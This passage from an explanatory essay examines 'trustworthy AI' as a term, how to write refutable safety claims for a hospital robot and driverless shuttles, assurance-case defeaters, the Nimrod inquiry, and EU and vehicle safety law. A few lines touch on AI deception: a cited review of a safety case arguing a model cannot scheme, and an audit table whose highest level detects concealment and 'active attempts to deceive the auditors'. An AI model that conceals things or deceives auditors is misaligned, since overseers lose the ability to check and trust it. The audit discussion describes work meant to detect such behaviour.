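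As of December 2026, NIST's website still gives the 2023 wording, but NIST says a revision is in progress, so a claim that refers to NIST's characteristics should name the version. In Europe, the decision to write separate standards for accuracy and robustness is a small step towards replacing "trustworthy" with separate claims.

### Whether a machine can deserve trust

Some philosophers object to the word "trustworthy" itself. Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. According to Ryan, someone who trusts another person is ordinarily confident that the person will do something, believes they are competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they don't. AI can meet these three conditions. But someone who trusts also counts on the other person's goodwill or sense of obligation, and may feel betrayed. Ryan thinks AI cannot be trusted in this sense because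 it feels nothing towards anyone and cannot bear moral responsibility.

Ryan argues that trust is more than a rational prediction about what someone will do. He uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they don't trust him. If he mistreated them, they would be disappointed, as people reasonably are when a lift is out of order. On this view, the nurses can rely on the delivery robot as they rely on the lift.

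Ryan's more practical worry is about responsibility. If a hospital calls the robot trustworthy and it then delivers the wrong medicine, the word suggests that the robot let the patient down, when the people who built and deployed it should answer for the mistake. Ryan does not object to trusting those people or their organisations.

Computer scientist Joanna Bryson, writing in *AI & Global Governance* (2018), describes trust as a relationship between peers and argues that nobody should *need* to trust an AI system. Developers can measure how likely a system is to do its task, and they can record who wrote the code, which data they used and how they tested it. Society has long used records to hold banks and governments to account, even though the brains of the people who run them are harder to inspect than software. Bryson gives the example of driverless cars. After each death they had caused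 by 2018, the public learned within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. This depends on the company keeping and releasing its logs, so the public still has to place some trust in people.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and one of the 52 members of the EU expert group, attacked the group's central idea as soon as the guidelines appeared. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints in part, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government better at behaving unethically, and that talk of trustworthy AI served mainly to develop markets. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt,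 shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) set out and answer the argument that trustworthy AI is "conceptual nonsense". The argument is that only something with suitable motives, goodwill or moral obligations can be trustworthy, and AI has none of these. Calling AI either trustworthy or untrustworthy would therefore be a category mistake, like giving a number a colour. Zanotti and colleagues accept that current systems have none of these things but deny that trustworthiness requires them. They treat trust in AI as a separate notion that shares a core with trust between people, and they want it to cover the ethical choices in a system's design and use. In *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) add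 that the argument also assumes that people who speak of trusting AI mean it literally.

Ordinary usage partly supports the defenders. *Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 reply to critics, points out that people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's battered one that hasn't had a safety test in years. Anyone who thinks trust requires the possibility of betrayal has to explain why nearly everyone is mistaken to talk this way. Durán and Pozzi argue that such talk is figurative, since people don't expect an apology from a car that won't start.

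*Beyond the algorithm* (2026) explains Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp's account, in which being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations. They think goodwill can make someone more trustworthy, but they do not require it. An artefact gets its obligations from its functions, some of which come from the designer's intentions and others from a history of successful performance. The delivery robot ought to bring the right medicine because that is its function. This account gives the phrase "trustworthy robot" a meaning, but a buyer still needs a list of the robot's functions and evidence that it performs each one.

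So the person who writes the claim doesn't have to settle the philosophical dispute. Both sides want to know how the machine performs, and Metzinger's point about untrustworthy companies holds even if a robot can be trustworthy. For example, the robot could pass every technical test while the managers use its camera images to time how long each nurse spends at a bedside. Someone therefore has to make claims about the people and organisations as well. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, found that the usual guidelines differ on who or what people should trust, so they offer mixed advice about which people and organisations to cover.

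### Acceptable risk under another name

Laux and colleagues make a different objection. They argue that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act conflated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned systems whose risks were unacceptable and required any remaining risk in high-risk systems to be acceptable. To ensure a high level of trustworthiness, it required developers to put high-risk systems through a conformity assessment before selling them. Developers could choose to assess many of these systems themselves.

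One problem is that the proposal left most decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, which are value judgments, to technical experts, including developers with a product to sell. The people the system makes decisions about had no defined role. Assessing systems before sale also divides them sharply into trustworthy and untrustworthy before anyone has seen them in use. Laux and colleagues think that trustworthiness requires continuing controls, communication and accountability, both in the technology and in the institutions that use it.

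The Commission also hoped that trustworthy systems would lead people to trust AI and use it more. Laux and colleagues doubt that such trust can be engineered. When Britain required detailed annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, the openness seems only to have made the public more suspicious of scientists. They add that some groups have good reason to distrust credentials that others accept, because people with those credentials have discriminated against them.

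Their article deals with AI in public institutions, and legislators have since changed the text of the AI Act. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes that Article 1 of the final Act still promotes trustworthy AI, although it sets no explicit goal for human trust. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the Act more favourably. It treats the risk categories as a basis for signs of trustworthiness, such as the CE mark that high-risk systems carry to show they conform to the Act. A patient can't inspect a robot's software, so it is sensible to rely on a mark that officials oversee.

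That is a fair defence of the mark as a signal, but it doesn't answer the objection about who decides which risks are acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who criticised the draft's demand to reduce risk "as far as possible", also wanted regulators and the people affected to take part in that decision. In a hospital, those people would include the patients who share the corridors with the robot. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports a related criticism, that the Act pays too little attention to the relationships on which trust in healthcare depends.

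### What an umbrella term is good for

Engineers found a broad term like this useful long before the EU did. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) quotes the computer scientist Brian Randell, who wrote that "dependability" includes reliability, privacy, safety and security and is a convenient way to bring them into one framework. Without a shared heading, the team that measures how hard the robot bumps into people may never talk to the team that protects its images, and each may make changes that cause problems for the other. Britain's research programme on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems used its name as a shared heading, with separate groups for topics such as resilience, security and governance.

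Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, treat "trustworthiness" as a metaterm whose parts each project chooses for itself. The parts may include safety, security, privacy, usability and legal compliance, and the engineers consider the same set at every stage of development. They have to balance parts that conflict and argue, with evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough. Engineers who keep to such a list are less likely to overlook privacy until the system is already in use.

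This defence works for the name of a programme or the title of a checklist. Similarly, "AI safety" is useful as the name of a research field but uninformative as a description of a product. Because each project chooses its own parts of trustworthiness, two robots can both be "trustworthy" in Putzer and Wozniak's sense even if only one of their makers considered privacy.

### Separate claims for the delivery robot

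The practical replacement is a claim for each property, with its own evidence. For the hospital's robot it might look like this, with invented figures:

| Property | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | In the main building, at up to 1 m/s, the robot injures someone no more than once in 20,000 trips | A hazard analysis, and 60,000 trips without an injury |
| Reliability | It delivers 99% of urgent medicines within 15 minutes | Time stamps from the pharmacy and the wards |
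| Security | Nobody on the visitors' network can steer it or open its drawers | Trial break-ins by an outside team |
| Privacy | It deletes camera images after seven days | Inspection of the storage, including backups |
| Fairness | It detects people in wheelchairs as often as people on foot, to within one percentage point | 5,000 staged encounters with each group |
| Accountability | Staff can check any incident reported within seven days against the images | Unannounced drills |

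The evidence for the safety claim is stronger than the evidence for the security claim, and the single word "trustworthy" would hide that difference. The 60,000 trips support the safety claim with 95% confidence, by the same factor of three that applied to the taxis. The security evidence is weaker because a failed break-in shows only that this team didn't find a way in. A buyer who sees the two claims separately can ask for more security work without reopening the safety claim.

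*The Legal Life of Trust* (Angel, 2026) warns that technical versions of trustworthiness are easy to audit but play down the power of AI companies and the vulnerability of everyone else. This table could have the same fault. The hospital should therefore add commitments by people, for example that managers won't use the images to monitor staff, the manufacturer won't train other products on them, and a named person will answer patients' complaints. An auditor can check the first two against access logs and the contract.

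The claims also need a statement of how the properties trade off. Suppose the hospital lowers the robot's top speed from 1 m/s to 0.7 m/s. The energy of a collision falls by about half, but a 400-metre trip takes nine and a half minutes instead of under seven, and the share of urgent medicines that arrive late rises from 1% to 4%. Deliveries become less reliable, and because a late antibiotic can harm a patient, the change also moves some of the risk from people in the corridor to people in bed. The hospital has to estimate both risks before it chooses a speed.

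Privacy and accountability conflict over how long to keep the camera images. Of the 40 incidents that staff reported last year, 28 were discovered within a day and 38 within a week. The hospital could state its choice this way: "We keep images for seven days. If we kept them for one day, we could have checked only 28 of last year's 40 incidents instead of 38, but an intruder could steal only a day of images instead of a week's. The privacy officer and the patients' council accepted this in May and will review it after any break-in." A patient who thinks that checking ten more incidents isn't worth the extra exposure can object to this choice and knows whom to ask.

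## Writing a safety claim and reviewing it

Splitting "trustworthy" into separate claims helps only if each claim is specific enough for an assessor to refute. Writers of safety cases usually take the top claim, which the whole argument has to support, from a template. Most templates contain a word such as "acceptably" or "sufficiently" that the writer is supposed to define, so a reviewer should first check whether the writer has defined it.

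### Standard forms of the top claim

The traditional form in Britain owes much to Tim Kelly of the University of York. In *Introduction to Safety Cases*, Kelly (2011) writes that a safety case argues that a system "will be acceptably safe in a given context". In a small example, he supports the top claim that a control system is safe with claims about three hazards: the designers have eliminated the first, the second has a yearly probability below one in a million, and the third below one in a thousand. The targets come from a separate document, so a reader has to look two levels down to find out what "safe" means.

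UL 4600 uses an older definition of a safety case from DefStan 00-56, a British defence standard. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the standard's newer wording, in which the case is intended to justify that a system is "acceptably safe". The writer still has to state the accepted level of safety, who accepted it and the context.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that an autonomous system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". It divides this into two claims, one about the system inside its defined operating context and one about the system outside it. The safety case for an autonomous taxi meant for dry weather therefore also has to cover unexpected rain. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises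 the verification stage.

The SACE pattern requires a definition of "sufficiently safe" and an argument that the definition is acceptable, but it supplies neither. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition exists and leave that research to others. They also cover only developers' work before deployment, although the top claim extends to the end of the system's life. A company that uses the pattern needs other guidance on how to show that its vehicles are still safe in their fifth year. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, includes defining acceptably safe behaviour among its objectives for autonomous systems, and it expects developers to provide evidence that they have met each objective.

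*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, states its top claim without the word "safe". The claim is that, within its defined scope, a system "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its lifecycle. Someone must still decide which risks are unacceptable. The framework also defines assurance as grounds for "sufficient confidence", without specifying how much confidence is sufficient. Kapusta and colleagues leave such details open so that developers can apply existing standards.

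This form also combines safety with usefulness, so a reconnaissance drone that harms no one but finds nothing would fail it. That suits a buyer who wants a working drone, but someone who hears only that the claim failed can't tell whether anyone was in danger.

A safety claim that includes a number also needs precise wording. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The top claim puts the probability that the agent will cause unacceptable harm over the next three months below 1 in 10,000. The claim includes any updates in that period, so it covers software that nobody has written yet. The case is a work in progress. It argues only that, once the controls and evidence exist, RobotCorp could make a case that the agent is ready to deploy.

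| Top claim | What the writer still has to fill in |
|---|---|
| Acceptably safe in a given context | The accepted risk, who accepted it, and the context |
| Sufficiently safe throughout its operational life | A definition of "sufficiently safe", a defence of that definition, and evidence from the years in use |
| Achieves its outcomes without unacceptable risks, within its scope | The scope, the outcomes, the unacceptable risks, how much confidence is enough, and what happens outside the scope |
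| Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm in three months | What counts as unacceptable harm, and why the figure holds for future updates |

A vague top claim is not a serious problem if the claims below it are precise, but it becomes one when a company publishes the top claim alone. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British inspectors, gives an example that begins "It is safe to restart the reactor" and notes that lower-level claims can make "safe" more precise.

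### From "the shuttle is safe" to a claim that can fail

Suppose a company plans to run six driverless shuttle buses between a town's railway station and its hospital, and writes "The shuttle is safe." (All figures for the shuttle are invented.) Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, use the term "concretion" for giving some part of a vague claim a more precise definition. The company needs to do that several times:

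| Step | The company's decision |
|---|---|
| Name the harm | Collisions that injure anyone, inside or outside the shuttle |
| Set a limit and get it accepted | Fewer than one per million km, agreed with the town council |
| State the conditions | The station–hospital route, in daylight, below 20 km/h |
| Identify the system | Shuttles running software version 4.2 |
| State the confidence and the evidence | 95%, from 3 million km without an injury collision |
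| Say what would end the claim | An injury collision, a new software version or a change to the route |

The claim now reads: "On the station–hospital route, in daylight and below 20 km/h, shuttles running version 4.2 have fewer than one injury collision per million km. We claim this with 95% confidence because our shuttles have driven 3 million km without an injury collision."

The council may find "one per million km" hard to judge. If each shuttle drives 120 km a day, the fleet covers 720 km a day. A rate exactly at the limit would then mean an injury collision about every four years. Councillors can compare that with the record of the buses that serve the hospital now.

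The 3 million km figure is calculated with the same factor of three as the taxi's test distance. Even shuttles with half the permitted rate of injury collisions would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one, so the company should expect to pass only if its shuttles' rate is far below the limit.

One injury collision in 3 million km would remove the support for the claim, because the 95% upper bound would then be about 1.6 per million km. It would not prove that the true rate is above the limit. To show that with 95% confidence, an assessor would need seven collisions in the same distance. With one to six, the assessor could not show either that the shuttle meets the limit or that it exceeds it. The company should therefore agree beforehand what happens after the first collision, because it will then be tempted to argue that the claim has not been refuted.

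The rate also leaves out passengers who fall when the shuttle brakes hard without hitting anything. At these speeds, falls may well injure more people than collisions do. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, points out that clients often don't mention expectations that seem obvious to them, and passengers obviously expect to stay on their feet. The company therefore adds three constraints to the claim:

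| Constraint | Evidence |
|---|---|
| When an ambulance approaches with its siren on, the shuttle clears its path within 15 seconds | 300 staged encounters without a failure |
| The shuttle brakes no harder than 1.5 m/s² unless it has to avoid a collision | Brake logs, with video of every harder stop |
| When daylight fades, the shuttle stops at the next bus stop and a driven bus takes over | Trials on 40 evenings |

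The 300 encounters show with 95% confidence that the shuttle fails to clear the way less than 1% of the time under the staged conditions.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The company now has to connect its evidence to its claim. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a strict way of doing this in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), because they had seen existing assurance cases work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. A claim is a statement that something has a property, for example that the shuttle meets the limit. Evidence consists of facts, such as the mileage log. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Kelly holds that evidence needs this explanation and that an argument without evidence is unfounded.

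Assurance 2.0 also uses side claims, which justify a particular step in the argument. (Even here the bare adjective survives. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) gives "The train is safe" as its example of a claim.) The shuttle's argument uses all five kinds of step that Bloomfield and colleagues list:

- **Concretion** replaces "safe" with the collision limit and the constraints.
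- **Decomposition** divides the whole into separate claims about collisions, ambulances, braking and dusk.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about the station–hospital route with one about the test route where the shuttles actually drove.
- **Calculation** turns 3 million km without an injury collision into an upper bound on the rate.
- **Evidence incorporation** links the claim about those 3 million km to the mileage log and the incident reports.

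The substitution needs a side claim that the two routes are equally demanding. In an ordinary report, this assumption might never appear in writing.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would overturn a claim or a step in the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater gives a reason why the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is sound.

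According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim with an open defeater (an unresolved doubt) counts as unsupported under Assurance 2.0, and so does every claim above it, up to the top-level claim. The developer must either refute the defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) advises reviewers of safety-critical systems to check that someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk behind each residual doubt.

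Doubts have to be specific too. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safety case claiming that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, to which someone objects that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. The paper recommends that developers record who raised a doubt, when, for which version and part of the system, where it applies, why it matters and how they dealt with it. It cites Rushby's point that a challenge without a defined scope cannot be falsified, which makes "The shuttle might hit someone" useless as a defeater. The company could investigate a more specific doubt, such as "The shuttle may fail to detect people who step out from behind parked vans, because the test route had no parking."

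### Attacking the shuttle claim

A reviewer reads the mileage log and finds that the company installed version 4.2 halfway through the trial. This is an undercutting defeater, because the trial did cover 3 million km, but the software in the claim drove only 1.5 million of them. Based on that distance alone, the upper bound is two injury collisions per million km, twice the limit.

The company might reply that the update changed only the door chime. If a code inspection confirmed this, it would refute the defeater. If the update changed how the shuttle detects pedestrians, the company can't assume that the new version is at least as good as the old one, because fixing one kind of mistake may introduce another.

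Next the reviewer visits both routes. Pedestrians cross in front of the shuttle four times per km on the test route, which runs through a business park, and twelve times per km on the route to the hospital. If collisions come only from these crossings and each crossing is equally risky, 3 million km in the business park provide only as much evidence as 1 million km on the hospital route. This defeater alone raises the upper bound to three per million km, and the two together raise it to six. At six per million km, the fleet would injure someone about every 230 days instead of every four years.

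Six is the highest rate that the evidence doesn't rule out, not an estimate of the shuttle's true rate, which may be far lower. The figure could still be too low if crossings near the hospital are more dangerous, for instance because more pedestrians there walk slowly or can't see well.

The reviewer also asks how the company would have learned of an injury. If a cyclist fell after touching the shuttle and rode home with a broken wrist, the injury might not appear in the incident reports. This possibility is an undermining defeater, and the company can answer it by checking the shuttles' impact sensors and video against the reports. If the check found the injured cyclist, the reviewer would have a reason to doubt the claim itself.

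To support the claim by driving the real route alone, the company would need another 2.5 million km without an injury collision, which would take six shuttles more than nine years. Most of the missing evidence therefore has to come from other sources, such as staged crossings with dummies or an analysis of how often the shuttle came close to hitting someone. The company could also ask the council to accept a higher limit, as long as it does so openly.

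In the meantime, the evidence supports only a weaker claim: "For version 4.2 on the station–hospital route, our evidence supports only a limit of six injury collisions per million km, if each crossing there is as risky as one on the test route. An attendant with an emergency brake will ride in every shuttle until our evidence supports the limit of one." The attendant is a sensible addition. Shaw argues that the required confidence should rise with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, because more automation makes a person less likely to notice a problem and step in.

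### Stating how much confidence the evidence gives

The 95% in the shuttle claim accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the route was too easy or the log incomplete. If one trial in ten had a hidden flaw that let any shuttle pass, a shuttle whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass 14.5% of the time instead of 5%. Nobody knows the real proportion of flawed trials, so the company can't correct the percentage.

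One alternative is to count doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 3|5 means that the developer has resolved three of the five defeaters, or doubts, identified. The notation records progress, but it isn't a probability. A doubt about the door chime counts as much as one about the route, and a developer can improve the score by listing doubts that are easy to resolve.

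In Assurance 2.0, confidence depends on how well the evidence supports the argument, whether the developer has dealt with the defeaters, and which doubts remain. Probabilities can help with the first, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats a claim's probability as meaningless while a defeater of that claim is open. Bloomfield and colleagues call combining all these doubts into one figure "very much a research topic" and expect many assessments to stay qualitative. A reader of the shuttle case learns more from "95% against chance, with the difference between the routes unresolved" than from any single percentage.

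Confidence also depends on how closely an outsider has looked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
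| AAL-2, moderate | At least some months | Sloppy safety practice; cherry-picked test results |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Active attempts to deceive the auditors |

The level describes how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company or its model is. In principle, an audit could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. As with "SIL 3 certified", a reader who sees "Audited to AAL-2" therefore has to ask what exactly the auditor concluded.

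Brundage and colleagues give suitably modest example conclusions. In the AAL-1 example, the auditors report that in three weeks, with only the access a customer's software would have, they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit could miss an ability that takes more skill to bring out. In the AAL-2 example, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought the other two levels might follow in 2027 with enough investment.

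They also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any assumption no longer holds. Shuttle companies could adopt this rule immediately. The claim for version 4.2 would then expire on the day the company installs version 4.3, so nobody would have to discover the change halfway through a log.

### The Nimrod and "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, after nearly four years of work and at a cost of more than £400,000. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review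 of Books). The work was fatally undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

People who already believe a system is safe tend to treat open hazards as unfinished paperwork. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that 40% of the risks in the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel could meet hot pipes. Officials nevertheless signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the case, and very few of them knew it existed.

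The 30 years of flying had the same weakness as the shuttle's 3 million km. By 2006 the aircraft were older and harder to maintain, and the air force had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s. Much of the good record therefore came from conditions that no longer applied. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which had come to seem normal.

Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "Risk Cases", to draw attention to managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also endorsed advice from York that the cases should argue "the risks are controlled", not "the system is safe". The new wording is better, but people who already thought the Nimrod was safe could just as easily have written that its risks were controlled. "Every hazard in the log is closed" would have been harder to defend, because anyone could have refuted it by opening the log.

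Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, but the evidence for this is thin. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, report the criticism that there is no robust evidence that they work as a regulatory approach, and acknowledge that organisations adopt them because the idea seems sound. It is therefore plausible but unproven that refutable claims lead to fewer accidents, though they do make it easier for reviewers to find mistakes.

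### Whether precise figures mislead as much as vague words

Someone could object that figures make the problem worse. "Fewer than one per million km" sounds scientific, so a councillor may question it less than a plain "safe". In the example, the evidence supported only a limit six times as high. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide describes risk analyses of real plants that look impressive but rest on insufficient or unreliable data, and that operators sometimes use to justify doing nothing. Haddon-Cave similarly warns of "false comfort in complexity", having seen diagrams of safety arguments that were yards long.

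The objection holds for readers who see only the number. But the reviewer could work out the factor of six because the company had stated its limit, software version, route and mileage. If the company had written only "the shuttle is safe", it could have admitted that the software had changed and the test route was easier, and still insisted that the shuttle was safe.

The remedy is to state the assumptions wherever the figure appears, including in the summary. The nuclear inspectors complain that summaries often don't mention poor data, so decision-makers never learn of it. Writers should also leave out figures they can't support. RobotCorp would need about 30,000 three-month periods without unacceptable harm to support its figure of 1 in 10,000 from experience alone. Without that record, the figure would have to come mostly from judgments about the controls, and a description of those controls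 might be more useful to readers.

A precise claim doesn't need a number. The Nimrod's crews would have learned more from "Fuel can leak onto a hot pipe in this bay, and the bay has no fire suppression system" than from any probability.

### Questions for a reviewer

The first question follows the advice in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Several of the others adapt the nuclear inspectors' guide.

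1. Which part of the case looks weakest before you read the developer's own view of its weaknesses?
2. Where does the case define "safe", "acceptable" or "sufficient", and who outside the company agreed to that definition?
3. Which harms does the main figure leave out, and which constraints cover them?
4. Does the evidence come from this version of the system, in these conditions?
5. If the system had injured someone during the trial, how would the company have found out?
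6. Which doubts are still open, and who accepted the risk behind each one?
7. Have the people who operate and maintain the system read the case, and do they recognise the system it describes?
8. What observation or change would make the company withdraw the claim, and did it say so in advance?

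## What the wording decides in law, standards and marketing

The terms used in laws and standards can determine whether a product needs an outside check before sale, or what a carmaker may call its driving software. A company can't rewrite these terms the way it can rewrite the claims in its own safety case.

### "Safety component" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties, including the robustness requirement in Article 15, on high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a "safety component" of a product covered by certain EU product laws, such as those on lifts, toys and gas appliances, or is such a product itself. This rule applies only if the product also needs an assessment by an outside body.

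Under the Act's original definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure endangered people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat these as alternative tests. One concerns what the provider (the company that supplies the AI) intends the system to do, and the other concerns what happens if the system goes wrong. Most of the Commission's examples are easy to sort:

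| What the AI does | Does it aim to prevent harm? | Could its failure hurt someone? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a factory robot when a person enters its cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Times a lift's doors for efficiency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a gas appliance burn fuel efficiently | No | Yes, if a fault could cause carbon monoxide or fire | Yes |
| Schedules heating around a household's habits | No | No | No |
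| Recommends music in a toy | No | No | No |

The provider has much more control over the purpose test, which relies mainly on the provider's own instructions, technical documents and advertising. If it were the only test, a carmaker could describe its lane assistance as a comfort feature and avoid the classification. The description makes no difference under the failure test, because lane assistance that steers unexpectedly can cause a collision.

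The Commission's draft also limits the failure test to dangers that are more than theoretical. Serious psychological trauma counts, but inconvenience and purely financial loss don't. A smart thermostat normally falls outside the definition because a fault causes only discomfort or a higher bill. The draft allows exceptions where a fault could endanger someone's health, which might well include a thermostat in a frail person's home in winter.

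### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition, but by less than the argument over it suggests. According to its recitals, the old wording was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. The Omnibus kept the failure test and added a sentence under which a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

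They also added three paragraphs to Article 6, which Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists as applying from 2 August 2028. Paragraph 1a excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of, for example, convenience, automation or quality control. Paragraph 1b brings a system back in if its failure would endanger health and safety. Under paragraph 1c, an outside assessment no longer counts towards the high-risk conditions if the product needs it only for reasons such as radio interference.

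The lift doors and the gas appliance therefore remain safety components. The position is less clear when only property is at risk. Suppose an AI system optimises a boiler's water pressure, and a fault could flood an empty cellar but not hurt anyone. The definition still mentions property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. A provider could argue that paragraph 1a excludes the system and paragraph 1b does not reverse that exclusion. An opponent could reply that preventing a flood is a safety matter, so paragraph 1a never applied. The text doesn't settle this, and the Commission's draft guidelines quote the older definition.

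Industry groups had wanted relief from what CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* called a "double or even triple layer of regulation" for companies that sector rules already covered. The trade union federation industriAll Europe replied in a letter to the European Parliament's lead negotiator that companies could already combine the AI Act's checks with their existing product assessments. It also opposed any narrower definition of "safety component". Parliament adopted the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

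Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* illustrates the unions' case with a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. The AI fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver has to brake instead. The European Trade Union Confederation fears that narrowing the definition further could leave such a system outside the high-risk category.

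The enacted definition doesn't exclude the forklift's braking system, because the system's purpose is plainly to prevent collisions. The forklift is outside the Act's directly applicable duties because the Omnibus moved machinery out of that regime. It required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Act's duties for AI in other regulated products begin on the same day, so machinery falls behind only if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules. Both are reasonable worries, but a better definition of "safety component" would not fix either. The consumer organisation BEUC also focused on scope in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), welcoming the decision to keep toys and medical devices in the Act and regretting the treatment of machinery.

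A similar division of laws limits the classification's effect on cars. The Commission gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component, but the consolidated text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to the product group that includes road vehicles. The detailed requirements for a driverless taxi therefore have to come from vehicle law.

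### Three legal tests for a driverless car

US vehicle law, which dates from 1966, defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, most of which test particular features of conventional cars. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a March 2026 briefing by the law firm Sidley, reported that there was no federal regulation specifically for automated driving. The main control is therefore the regulator's power to require recalls.

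Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires prior approval. A minister may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person monitoring it. "Safely" means to an "acceptably safe standard", which is vague on its own, but the Act also requires the minister to publish a statement of safety principles and have particular regard to it. The principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim is a positive risk balance for the whole road network. The government asked for evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025.

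The UN's vehicle rules now combine the American and British ideas. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted its regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and other vehicles (the final number is from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules). The central principle of the January draft is that a system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026)).

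| | US vehicle law | Britain's 2024 Act | UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | No unreasonable risk | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, with safer roads overall | No unreasonable risk, and at least the level of a competent and careful driver |
| Before use | The manufacturer certifies compliance | A minister authorises the vehicle | An approval authority examines the manufacturer's case |
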